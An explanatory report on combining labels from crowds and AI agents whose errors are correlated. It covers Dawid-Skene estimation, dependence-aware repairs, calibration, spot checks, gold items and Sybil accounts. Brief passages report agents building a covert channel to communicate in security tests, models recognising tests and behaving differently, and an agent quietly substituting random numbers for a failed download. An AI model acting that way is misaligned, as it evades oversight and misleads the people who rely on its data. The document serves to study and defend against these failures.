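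The remedy is to use different models of similar quality. Chen found a plain error correlation of 0.80 between runs of one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Groups of three answers from different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than groups of three from one model.

**Shared training data.** Developers train on overlapping text and sometimes on the outputs of one another's models, which is a plausible cause of the correlation that remains between families. The evidence is indirect because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Family only weakly predicts how correlated two models are. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same developer had a correlation only 0.05 higher than two from different developers. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, and the most similar of all were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and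 Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random seed. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Sharing a base model therefore makes errors more alike, but the researchers could not identify why the newest models from rival companies are more alike than these two judges.

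Rewording a shared prompt seems to do little to stop models from making the same mistakes. When Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' output more random, the effective number stayed at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9.

Contributors can make the same mistake when they all lack the same information. Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian law benchmark concerned a specific government resolution that the prompt did not include, so none of the models had it. Similarly, none of the Galaxy Zoo volunteers had instructions about disks. The project can fix this kind of error itself if somebody notices it.

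Some items, such as blurred photographs, are hard for everyone. To see how much of the correlation between models' errors this explains, Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators had disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors within each group. The correlation was 0.06 after shuffling, compared with 0.39 in the real data, so difficulty for people explains only a small part of it.

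But this test would not count an item as hard if it is easy for people, even when it is hard for every model. Hossain and colleagues instead measured difficulty by the errors of five weaker models. Controlling for this measure left the correlation between six leading models almost unchanged in one dataset, at 0.47, and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 in another.

Some of the questions may be faulty. One of the ten hardest Colombian questions had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". As models improve, faulty questions will make up a growing share of their errors, which could partly explain the finding that more accurate models fail together more often.

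Agents can also acquire shared errors during the work, when they read one another's answers. In *POIROT* (2026), groups of agents voted on which member had caused a failure. When they voted separately, they were unanimous in 0% to 39% of cases, depending on the model and the task. After each agent read the others' assessments of their own work, the groups were unanimous in 30% to 79%. In a simulated trading team, agents running a DeepSeek model identified the fault correctly in 35% of votes before reading the assessments and 9% afterwards.

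Discussion can remove useful disagreement even when accuracy holds up. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), agents answered medical exam questions, read a report on the group's answers and then answered again. An agent that had been right but in the minority switched to the majority's answer more than half the time. The final accuracy was within one point of the original majority's, but the agents now largely agreed, so a doctor could no longer rely on disagreement to decide which answers to check.

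Larger models are less likely to copy their peers' mistakes. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) had models answer after seeing seven peers give the same wrong answer. The larger models adopted it about 7% of the time and the smallest ones 28%. Even the lower rate could be a problem in a long exchange, because each agent that adopts the wrong answer adds to the majority that the next one sees.

Conferring is the easiest of these causes to prevent, because a project can record every agent's answer before any agent sees another's. This works only if the agents can't communicate with each other on their own, and in OpenAI's security tests in July 2026, agents built a channel for doing so.

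## Can statistics find the reliable contributors without an answer key?

Statistics can find the reliable contributors without an answer key if contributors make their mistakes independently. A project can then work out how often each one is wrong from the pattern of agreement among them, and give the more accurate ones more weight. When some contributors share their mistakes, the same calculation can wrongly rate them as the most reliable and produce worse results than an unweighted vote.

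The standard method comes from medicine, where doctors' records of the same patient can conflict and there may be no way to tell who was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when the patient's true response is unavailable. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls their model "a workhorse for crowdsourcing".

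### The Dawid-Skene model

The model assumes that every item has a true answer that nobody observes. Every contributor has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true answer. One doctor may miss a third of real cases but almost never report a case that isn't there, and the matrix records those two error rates separately. The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one contributor's vote doesn't affect the probability of another's. The probability of a set of votes, given the true answer, is then the product of the matching entries in the contributors' matrices.

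If the project had the true answers, it could count each contributor's errors. If it had the error rates, it could work out the most probable answers. It has neither, so the algorithm starts with a guess, usually the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

1. **Estimate the error rates.** For each contributor, take the items whose true answer is currently thought to be t, and find the share to which the contributor gave answer a. An item that is 70% likely to be t counts as 0.7 of an item. Also record p(t), the share of all items whose answer is t.
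2. **Re-estimate the answers.** For each item and each possible answer t, multiply p(t) by every contributor's rate of giving the answer they gave when the truth is t. Divide by the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this expectation-maximisation, or EM.

Suppose doctors A, B and C each read the same 200 records and decide whether the patient had a certain condition. In each row of this table, the majority answered yes for half the records and no for the other half.

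| How the doctors voted | Records | Chance the majority is right, after one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 90 | 99% | 98% |
| C was outvoted | 42 | 87% | 90% |
| B was outvoted | 42 | 87% | 90% |
| A was outvoted | 26 | 68% | 38% |

The first guess is that the majority is always right. In step 1, A agrees with the majority on 174 of the 200 records, so A's estimated accuracy is 87%. B and C each agree with it on 158, which gives 79%. The votes are symmetrical, so each estimate is the same whichever of the two answers is true.

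For step 2, take a record on which A voted yes and the other two voted no. If the correct answer is yes, the probability of these votes is 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.038. If the correct answer is no, the probability is 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.081. Both answers are equally common, so the chance that A is right is 0.038 / (0.038 + 0.081), or 32%. The majority's answer is still more likely to be correct, but by a smaller margin than before.

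Each further round raises the estimated chance that A is right on these records, which passes 50% in the seventh round and settles at 62%. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". Its final estimates are 90% accuracy for A and 70% for B and C. I used the same accuracies to build the table, so the algorithm recovered them from the votes alone. Following A on the 26 disputed records raises overall accuracy from 87% to 90%.

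### Why agreement reveals skill

The information about doctors' accuracy comes from how often they agree with each other. If we define a doctor's edge as the share of answers they get right minus the share they get wrong, a doctor who is right 90% of the time has an edge of 0.8. If two doctors err independently, the share of records on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their edges.

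A and B agree on 132 records and disagree on 68, a difference of 64 out of 200, or 0.32. The figure for A and C is also 0.32, and for B and C it is 0.16. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge, so that square is 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64. A's edge is therefore 0.8, which means A is right 90% of the time.

Statisticians call a model identifiable when perfect knowledge of the data would leave only one possible set of values for its unknowns. Identifiability here requires at least three contributors with some skill, because two would give only one equation for two unknowns. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* describes methods for full confusion matrices, including one that compares three groups of contributors.

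But 0.64 has a second square root, −0.8. The votes fit equally well if A is right 10% of the time, B and C are right 30% of the time, and every answer is the reverse of the model's. The project therefore has to assume that most contributors do better than chance, which it does by starting from the majority vote.

One contributor who does worse than chance is no problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a vote on a yes-or-no question the weight log[αβ / ((1 − α)(1 − β))], where α is how often the contributor is right when the truth is yes and β is how often they are right when it is no. The weight is zero for someone who guesses and negative for someone who is usually wrong, so a yes from the latter counts as evidence for no.

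Even when the assumptions hold, EM can settle on a poor solution if its starting estimate is bad. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) therefore computes a first estimate of the confusion matrices with a separate method, which gave better results than starting EM at random. EM also needs enough votes from each person. A yes-or-no task has two error rates per contributor, but a full matrix for the 48 choices in Snapshot Serengeti would have 2,256, far too many to estimate from most volunteers' votes. A project with many categories has to use a simpler model, such as one accuracy per person.

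### Gains with independent contributors

Space Warps, a Zooniverse project, used confusion matrices to search for gravitational lenses in about 430,000 images from a telescope in Hawaii. The project mixed in training images, some with a simulated lens and others that experts had found to contain none (Marshall and colleagues, *Space Warps*, 2015). The software used each volunteer's answers on these images to estimate the share of lenses they spotted and the share of empty images they correctly passed over. This is the Dawid-Skene model with a partial answer key.

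Every survey image started with a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing a lens, and volunteers' votes raised or lowered that chance. Suppose a volunteer is right 90% of the time on both kinds of image. Their report of a lens multiplies the odds by nine, and a report of no lens divides them by nine. The project counted an image as a detection if its chance rose above 95% and retired it if the chance fell below 1 in 10 million. Six such volunteers in a row reporting a lens would be enough for a detection, and four reporting no lens would be enough for a rejection. A newcomer's estimated accuracy started at 50% on both kinds of image, so their votes had no effect until they had classified some training images.

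The system found about 90% of the simulated lenses with very few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues gave every volunteer the same fixed weight, the detection rate never reached 80% in the first stage of the search or 60% in the harder second stage. The team had selected simulated lenses that were reasonably visible, so real lenses may be harder to find. The team also ran an EM version that estimated all the volunteers' error rates and all the images' probabilities together. It did about as well in the first stage and perhaps slightly better in the second, but the second stage had too few test images to be sure.

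A simulation can test the method with less helpful contributors. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated twelve annotators labelling 1,500 items. Five were experts, right 85% to 97% of the time, and five were mediocre, right 58% to 72% of the time. The other two, described as adversarial, were right 35% to 50% of the time. In a second version, two more mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones. In a third, the original twelve missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms.

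| Annotators | Votes per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two adversarial | 3 | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| Two adversarial | 7 | 91.0% | 97.0% |
| None adversarial | 3 | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| None adversarial | 7 | 94.2% | 97.2% |
| Two adversarial, positives often missed | 3 | 79.4% | 88.1% |
| Two adversarial, positives often missed | 7 | 86.8% | 97.5% |

With three votes per item, the adversarial annotators lowered the majority vote's score by about four points and the Dawid-Skene model's by half a point. The model helped most in the third version, where it could learn that a "no" vote was weaker evidence than a "yes" vote.

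Beskorovainyi also tested a simpler rule from a production system. It adds 0.1 to an annotator's weight for each agreement with the group's verdict and subtracts 0.1 for each disagreement, up to a maximum of 2. With three votes per item, the rule was exactly as accurate as the majority vote, because nearly everyone's weight had risen to the maximum.

These are favourable conditions for the model. The simulated annotators vote independently by construction, and even the adversarial ones never coordinate.

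### Five copies and four people

Suppose five copies of one AI agent join four people on a yes-or-no task. The agent is right 70% of the time, and its copies always agree. Each person is right 80% of the time, independently of everyone else.

The copies cast five of the nine votes, so their answer always wins the majority. The algorithm starts from that answer, and step 1 rates each copy as 100% accurate. A person agrees with the copies when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time, so step 1 rates the people as 62% accurate. Step 2 then leaves every answer unchanged, and the algorithm stops. It reports near-certainty about every item but is right on 70% of them.

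If the project counted the five copies as one vote, a majority of the resulting five votes would be right 93% of the time.

Copies can mislead the Dawid-Skene algorithm even when they are a minority. With three copies and four people, a plain majority vote is right 82% of the time, since the people can overrule the copies when all four agree. The algorithm does worse because it treats the copies' agreement with one another as evidence of skill. Its first round rates the copies at 88% and the people at 74%. Three votes at 88% outweigh four at 74%, so the copies' answer now prevails even when all four people disagree with it. Later rounds raise the copies' rating further, and the algorithm's accuracy falls back to 70%.

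Something similar may happen with real models. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) combined the judgments of 11 to 20 small language models on six datasets of questions with two possible answers. The Dawid-Skene model beat the majority vote on three datasets, by 3 to 11 points. On two others, which asked which of two chatbot responses was better or safer, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 70% for the majority vote. It did slightly worse than the majority vote on the sixth. Kohli's test of nine larger models had similarly mixed results.

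### What the repairs need to know

The simplest fix is to merge duplicates. A project that runs its own agents has a record of which model produced each answer, so it can count all runs of one model as a single vote. An open project can look for accounts that agree suspiciously often, but two excellent contributors also agree often. Different models are harder still because their errors partly overlap, so merging their votes discards information, while counting them separately overstates how much independent evidence there is.

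Another approach is to estimate how strongly each pair of contributors depends on each other. Balasubramanian and colleagues do this with an Ising model. For each true answer, the logarithm of the probability of a set of votes is a constant plus one term for each contributor who votes yes and one for each pair who both vote yes. A positive pair term means that the two vote yes together more often than their separate habits would predict. In the most general version, the pair terms can depend on whether the true answer is yes or no.

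They illustrate the danger of ignoring these terms with three invented annotators. Annotators 1 and 3 tend to vote yes together, and annotator 2 tends to vote against both. On one item, annotators 2 and 3 vote yes and annotator 1 votes no. A calculation that uses each annotator's correct error rates but assumes independence gives a 97% probability that the true answer is yes. The correct probability is 4%, because this combination of votes occurs 0.48% of the time when the true answer is no and only 0.02% of the time when it is yes.

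The example shows how wrong a single answer can be, but it exaggerates how much accuracy is lost overall. Across all eight possible sets of votes, the calculation that assumes independence is right about 84% of the time, compared with 86% for the correct calculation.

The gains were larger on real data. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three yes-or-no tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is correct. They fitted every method without an answer key.

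| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted votes, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Pair terms that ignore the true answer | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Pair terms that depend on the true answer | 90% | 79% | 68% |

This repair needs many items that the same contributors have all labelled. Six models form 15 pairs, and the project had 1,000 to 3,000 items to estimate them from. A thousand volunteers form 499,500 pairs, and most of those pairs may never have seen the same image. The method therefore suits a fixed panel of AI models much better than an open crowd.

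CARE, a method from Zhao and colleagues, looks for the causes of shared error instead. Its first version appeared in 2025 as *From Many Voices to One*. CARE assumes that judges' scores depend on both the true quality of an item and a few hidden confounders, other features that sway many judges at once. Length is a typical confounder, since a model may give long answers higher scores whether or not they are better.

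CARE splits the statistical dependence between judges into links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model, and a few factors that affect many judges together. It then selects one of these factors as quality and scores the items mainly on that. On a set of peer reviews, one of the remaining factors correlated at 0.49 with review length, which suggests that the method had found a real bias.

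CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. Its headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error on one dataset relative to a majority vote, which is a weak way to combine numerical scores. Relative to a simple average on the same dataset, the reduction was 9%. On the six datasets with two possible answers, one of CARE's two versions came first on five. Neither version was consistently better, so a project without an answer key would have trouble choosing between them. On a dataset of people's preferences between Reddit replies, one version was right 70% of the time and the other was right 54% of the time, which was less often than the majority vote.

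The method also has to identify which factor is quality. One version assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. The other uses the same assumption to tell good items from bad ones, and needs three groups of judges that are independent once quality and the confounders are fixed. The assumption fails if, for example, length influences every judge more than quality does. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of items with human ratings when the assumption is in doubt.

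### When votes can't settle it

In some cases, no method can separate truth from shared error using votes alone. For example, two quite different explanations fit the votes of the five copies and four people.

In the first explanation, the people are right 80% of the time and the copies 70%. In the second, the copies are always right, and the people all rely on the same misleading cue. The cue points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each person follows it 80% of the time. Both explanations predict the same votes in the same proportions, so collecting more items wouldn't show which is correct. But they give different true answers for 30% of the items.

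A statistical test could still show that something is wrong with the Dawid-Skene result. If the copies were always right and the people erred independently at 62% accuracy, two people would agree on 53% of items, but they actually agree on 68%. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend checking for such leftover correlations before relying on a model that assumes independence. The test shows that the people have something in common beyond the copies' answer, but not whether it is the truth or a shared mistake.

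The project needs outside information to choose between the explanations. It may have good reason to believe that people with different backgrounds don't all follow one misleading cue, but copies of a model certainly share their errors. Contributors who coordinate to poison a dataset can exploit the same ambiguity. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite work on arbitrarily correlated adversaries, but that work relies on labelled data.

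### What a few known answers add

A few gold items can settle the question. If the copies are always right, they will answer all of ten gold items correctly. If they are right 70% of the time, the chance of that is only 3% (0.7 to the tenth power). A single mistake on a sound gold item rules out the explanation that the copies are always right. Ten items are too few to measure a contributor's accuracy precisely, but here they only have to show which of two explanations is false.

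Gold items change almost nothing if the project simply adds ten of them to 1,000 ordinary items and reruns the Dawid-Skene algorithm. Even if the copies get three of the ten wrong, the algorithm still counts them as right on every ordinary item, so their rating drops only to 99.7%.

A better approach is to estimate error rates from gold items alone, as Space Warps did. With enough gold items, the project would find that the copies are right 70% of the time and the people 80%. But if it still treated the five copies as independent, they would outweigh the people unless all four people agreed against them, and the result would be right 82% of the time. The project needs both the correct error rates and a single vote for the copies to reach 93%. The gold items also help it identify the copies, by showing that they all miss the same questions.

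### Can a project trust the confidence figure?

The Dawid-Skene model gives each answer a probability, and a project may use these probabilities to decide when to stop collecting votes or which items to send to an expert. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) tested how well the confidence of aggregation methods matched their accuracy on 39 human-labelled datasets. They grouped each method's answers by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 12 percentage points for the majority vote and 14 for the Dawid-Skene model, with one method overconfident and the other underconfident.

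The majority vote was underconfident because its confidence is the winning answer's share of the vote, so a 6–4 result counts as 60%. If the ten voters are independent and each right 80% of the time, the six are right 94% of the time. The Dawid-Skene model was overconfident. Singer and colleagues prove that the ideal Bayesian calculation is perfectly calibrated when its model of the contributors is correct, so the overconfidence points to errors in the model or its estimates. One likely cause is that contributors make the same mistakes, since the model counts each repetition as new evidence.

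The study also compared people and language models on the same 800 pairs of sentences. For the majority vote, the error was 16.9 points with human labels and 1.5 with AI labels. For the Dawid-Skene model, it was 6.8 points with human labels and 8.9 with AI labels. The study tested AI labels on only two datasets, so it is too early to say that vote shares are generally a good measure of confidence for AI panels.

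A standard correction is temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With T = 2, odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, so a confidence of 99% falls to 91%. On the human datasets, temperature scaling cut the Dawid-Skene model's average error from 14 points to 6, but the majority vote's only from 12 to 11. Averaging the two methods' probabilities before scaling gave an error of 8 points.

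Temperature scaling never changes which answer is most probable, so it can make a project less confident in the copies' wrong answers but can't correct them. Choosing the temperature T also requires items with known answers.

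## Do expert spot checks and hidden test questions still work?

Random spot checks still give a valid estimate of the error rate, even if every contributor is a copy of one AI agent, as long as the expert checker is reliable. Hidden test questions are becoming somewhat less useful because contributors may recognise them and AI models are good at telling tests from real use.

Hidden test questions, or gold items, check contributors as they work to measure how good each one is, while spot checks sample submitted work to measure the quality of the dataset. People often confuse the two because both usually rely on answers from experts.

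### Why shared errors don't spoil a random sample

Suppose contributors have submitted 100,000 labels, and 2,000 of them are wrong. If the project picks one label at random for an expert to check, there is a 2% chance that it is wrong. That chance is the same whether 2,000 people made one mistake each or one AI model made them all, because only the project's random draw determines which label the expert sees.

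A spot check can therefore find errors that a vote misses. Kohli's nine models were wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items on which they all agreed. An expert who checked 50 of those items at random would have found four or five errors on average, and almost certainly at least one.

Suppose an expert checks 300 of the 100,000 labels and finds six errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%, or 700 to 4,300 wrong labels. The width of the interval depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so 300 checks would be about as informative for 10 million labels. Halving the width takes about four times as many checks. For example, 24 errors in 1,200 checks give an interval of 1.3% to 3.0%.

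If the expert finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding no errors in 300 checks therefore suggests that the rate is below about 1%, which could still mean almost 1,000 wrong labels.

The project has to draw individual labels at random, not whole batches. If it picks ten contributors and checks 30 labels from each, shared errors matter again, because one bad contributor can supply a tenth of the sample. If errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 checks are equivalent to only about 77 independent ones, by the same formula used for the effective number of votes.

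iNaturalist, where people post photographs of wild organisms for others to identify, has checked its own data this way. Its best records, called Research Grade, need at least two identifications and agreement among more than two-thirds of them. In four random samples from the first half of 2024, 12,464 of the 22,000 records were Research Grade, and about 95% of those were correct, according to iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024).

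Spot checks can also uncover kinds of error that nobody was looking for. In the first round, two of the incorrect Research Grade records combined photographs of unrelated organisms. iNaturalist estimated that the whole site had about 350,000 such records and gave users a new way to flag them. The estimate is very rough because it rests on only two cases, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40,000 to 1.3 million.

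### Rare errors that matter

A low error rate doesn't mean that a dataset is safe to use. Suppose only 100 of the 100,000 labels are wrong in a way that would change the study's conclusion. The chance that a random spot check includes even one of them is small unless the sample is large:

| Labels checked | Upper limit on the error rate if all are correct | Chance of checking at least one of the 100 harmful errors |
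|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

iNaturalist ran into the same problem with rare species. After two rounds, the interval for the accuracy of all Research Grade records was 94% to 97%. For fungi it was 74% to 100%, based on 19 records, and for rarely recorded African insects it was 15% to 95%, based on five. Even after 22,000 records, the samples of rare groups were too small, and the site concluded that it would probably need a separate, non-random sample aimed at them. These are also the records most likely to be wrong. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a 2026 discussion on the site's forum, users noted that accuracy in a later round was lowest for species and groups with 100 or fewer records.

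The remedy is to check more of the labels that would change the conclusion if they were wrong. Suppose the project picks out 2,000 such labels, for example every record of a rare species and of the animals people confuse with it, and these include 80 of the 100 harmful errors. An expert who spends all 300 checks on this group will find 12 of those errors on average. Even if the project chooses badly and the group contains only ten of the harmful errors, the expert has an 80% chance of finding at least one.

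In ecology, Baker and colleagues recommend sending experts the records of species that are rare, invasive, new to a scheme or outside their usual range. Mistakes about invasive species can be especially harmful. Adriaens, Tricarico and colleagues explain in *Data-validation solutions for citizen science data on invasive alien species* (2021) that EU law requires member states to detect listed species early and eradicate new arrivals quickly. A false record could start a pointless eradication effort, and a missed one could give the species time to spread.

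The same error can be harmless for one species and serious for another. In a doctoral thesis, Baker (2024) added errors to a dataset of UK butterflies and recalculated how much of each species' range lay in protected areas. The errors had little effect on the results for widespread species. For species with small ranges, false records tended to make the range look larger, which overstated the protected share when the true share was low and understated it when high.

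When an expert checks important labels more heavily than others, the error rate in the sample can't be used as the overall error rate. Suppose the expert checks 200 of the 2,000 important labels and finds 12 errors, then checks 100 of the other 98,000 and finds one. Dividing 13 errors by 300 checks gives 4.3%, which is far too high because the important labels had more errors and were overrepresented in the sample. The project should instead estimate the errors in each group separately and add them. A 6% error rate among the important labels means about 120 errors, and a 1% rate among the others means about 980, so the overall rate is about 1.1%. This is still a rough estimate, since the figure of 980 is based on a single error in 100 checks.

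The project should keep checking some of the other labels, because it can't foresee every harmful mistake. If volunteers label a rare animal as a common one that nobody thought to list as similar, the record will be among the 98,000.

Sampling by consequence is even more useful when reviewing a whole piece of research by an AI agent. If the agent made 2,000 decisions and one of them was to replace a failed download with random numbers, 100 random checks would have a 5% chance of including that decision. A reviewer who starts by tracing where each variable came from is much more likely to find it.

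### Why gold items are getting weaker

Companies commonly use gold items to measure the performance of crowd workers, according to Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2013), in *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale*. Gold items catch careless contributors before they have done much bad work. But someone has to establish the correct answers, and the contributors' responses add nothing new to the dataset, so projects tend to keep the set of gold items small and reuse it. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, show that workers who cooperate can exploit the small size of this set to recognise the gold items.

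A project can replace its gold items regularly. Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent application, describes a system that retires older items and those that are too subjective. The system also uses workers' responses and their accuracy to select new gold items. That saves expert time, but if the workers are AI agents that make the same mistake, the mistake could enter the answer key, and the project would then penalise anyone who answered correctly.

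Retiring subjective items leaves only those with clear answers, which are often easier than the rest of the work. A contributor who scores 98% on clear photographs may do much worse on blurred ones.

AI agents may also behave differently when they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that 12 AI models could distinguish tests from real use well above chance, and that the newest model in each proprietary family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it studied also differed between tests and real use.

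It is less clear how often models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that they can, with effects that vary in size and direction, but also a study that found small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

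This research mostly concerns tests of a model's abilities or safety, which can look different from ordinary use. One gold photograph among thousands of similar ones gives a model far fewer clues that it is being tested. The risk that a model recognizes a test is probably greater for long tasks, where an invented dataset or a planted error may look artificial. A project can reduce this risk by having an expert label a few real items chosen at random, then giving those items to later contributors as gold items.

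Failing hidden test questions is still strong evidence against a contributor, since an agent that recognised the test would have had good reason to do well. Passing them is weaker evidence that the contributor is reliable, because the agent may have recognised the test and taken more care than usual.

A spot check avoids this problem if the project draws its random sample after the work is submitted. An agent doing the work can't tell which items an expert will later check, so it can't take extra care over those alone. This also gives spot checks some value as a deterrent. iNaturalist drew its samples from records already on the site, some of them about ten years old, and only then looked for people to check them.

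### How reliable are the experts?

Choosing items at random protects a spot check from errors that contributors share, but not from the expert's own errors, which are common enough to matter.

In *Quantifying effectiveness and best practices for bumblebee identification from photographs*, Colgan, Hatfield and colleagues (2024) compared expert identifications of 486 bumblebees from photographs with independent identifications of the same bees from the specimens. The two matched for 462 bees, or 95.1%. They then sent 23 of the 24 disputed specimens to another expert, who agreed with the original specimen identification for 11, the photo identification for 10 and neither for 2. Counting an identification as correct if two experts supported it, they estimated that each method was wrong about 2.5% of the time. The true error rates could be higher, because two experts can make the same mistake.

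The errors were concentrated in a few species. Half of the 24 disagreements involved *Bombus rufocinctus*, which experts confused with at least four others. The experts also declined to name 7.6% of all the photographed bees, often because the bee was wet or the photograph didn't show its abdomen clearly. Adriaens and colleagues warn that some species are hard even for experts to identify without a specimen.

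Experts can do much worse on harder material. Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2016), in *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, asked people whether two bumblebee images from field guides showed the same species. Experts and non-experts were both right less than 60% of the time. The experts were more cautious about committing to an answer and more consistent when shown the same images again, but they were no more accurate overall, so an expert's consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Experts don't normally identify a bee by comparing two pictures, so this result is weak evidence of their accuracy in the field.

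An expert error rate of 2.5% would badly distort a spot check of good data. If 2% of the labels are wrong and the expert's errors are independent of them, the expert will disagree with about 4.4% of the labels. More than half of these disagreements will be the expert's mistakes.

Errors that the expert shares with the contributors distort the result in the other direction. An astronomer checking Galaxy Zoo's images of distant spirals, for example, would probably have approved many of the wrong labels, because the images didn't show the arms. The expert needs better evidence than the contributors had, such as a sharper image or the specimen itself.

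Experts can also influence one another. iNaturalist's checkers disagreed on only 1.6% of records in the first round and 1.2% in the second, but they could see each other's identifications, which iNaturalist acknowledges may have hidden some disagreement. A project can better estimate how often experts disagree by having two of them check some of the same items without seeing the original label or each other's answers.

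### The verification backlog

Many ecological schemes ask experts to verify every record, and there are too few experts to keep up. Baker and colleagues found that shortages in some regions and specialties leave gaps in the verified data and cause long delays. In the iNaturalist forum discussion, one identifier wrote that the backlog of records needing identification "grows and grows".

Checking even a sample can take a lot of work. iNaturalist (2024) needed more than 2,750 people to check its first sample of 10,000 records. In the next round, one volunteer spent five hours on 108 plant records, some from unfamiliar regions, and asked to be left out of future rounds. At that pace, checking 300 labels would take about 14 hours, and 100,000 would take about 4,600 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

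AI agents can add labels much faster than experts can read them, but the number of checks needed to estimate an overall error rate stays about the same. Checking every label may also be unnecessary. In the two schemes Baker studied for the thesis, identifications were generally at least 90% accurate before anyone verified them, so experts who checked them all would spend much of their time confirming correct answers. Baker suggests that schemes consider whether they need to verify every record.

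### When the agent knows more than the expert

A spot check measures how often the expert disagrees with the contributors. This rate is close to the contributors' error rate only if the expert is much more accurate than they are.

Suppose an AI agent is wrong on 1% of items and the expert on 2.5%, and their errors are independent. The expert will disagree with about 3.5% of the agent's answers, which makes the agent look more than three times as error-prone as it is. The agent will be right in about 70% of these disagreements. If the project replaces the agent's answers with the expert's whenever they differ, it will make the data worse.

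The project should therefore investigate disagreements before counting them as errors. It can ask another expert who hasn't seen either answer, or look for better evidence, such as a DNA test. It can also ask the agent to point to something the expert can check, such as the band of colour that separates two bee species. But an agent can give a convincing reason for a wrong answer, so the expert should record their own answer before reading the agent's explanation.

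Sometimes the expert won't be able to tell who is right. The project should report these cases separately, because counting them all as correct or all as wrong would hide the uncertainty. If an expert checks 300 items, finds six errors and can't judge another 15, the error rate in the sample is between 2% and 7%. If the expert can't judge 150 of the 300, the range is 2% to 52%, and more checks by the same expert won't narrow it much.

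## Can a track record be trusted when accounts are cheap?

Spot checks and gold items give a project a record of each account's good and bad work. The project can then save expert time by checking accounts with good records less often. This suits volunteers who keep one account for years, but it is riskier when one party can run a thousand accounts or when the model behind an account can change overnight.

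A simple reputation score is

(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

where "good" and "bad" are the numbers of items that the project has checked and found right or wrong. A new account scores 0.5, an account with one good item scores 0.67, and an account with 98 good items and no bad ones scores 0.99. The formula is known as Laplace's rule of succession. If every level of accuracy was equally likely before the first item, it gives the probability that the next item will be good.

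The score assumes that each account is one contributor and that a contributor's past quality predicts their future quality. Accounts that are easy to get undermine the first assumption, and AI agents can break both.

### One party with many accounts

Sybil identities are accounts that one party controls and presents as separate contributors. Suppose a project has 100 honest contributors and sends each item to five accounts chosen at random. If one party opens another 100 accounts, it will hold the majority on half of the items, and if it opens 900, it will hold the majority on 99%.

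AI agents make it easy to create many accounts. Moltbook, a social network for agents, launched in January 2026 and claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* that security researchers at Wiz found only about 17,000 people owned these agents, an average of 88 each. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts, because the site did not limit registrations.

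*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argued that a network of strangers can't reliably stop one person from posing as many without a trusted authority. The proof covers the other ways a network could try to tell newcomers apart.

The network could require each newcomer to complete a task that uses a lot of computing power. But the weakest honest member has to be able to finish it, so a party with 1,000 times that member's computing power can complete it for 1,000 accounts at once. All newcomers would also have to do the task at the same time. Otherwise, one party could use the same computer to complete it for any number of accounts, one after another.

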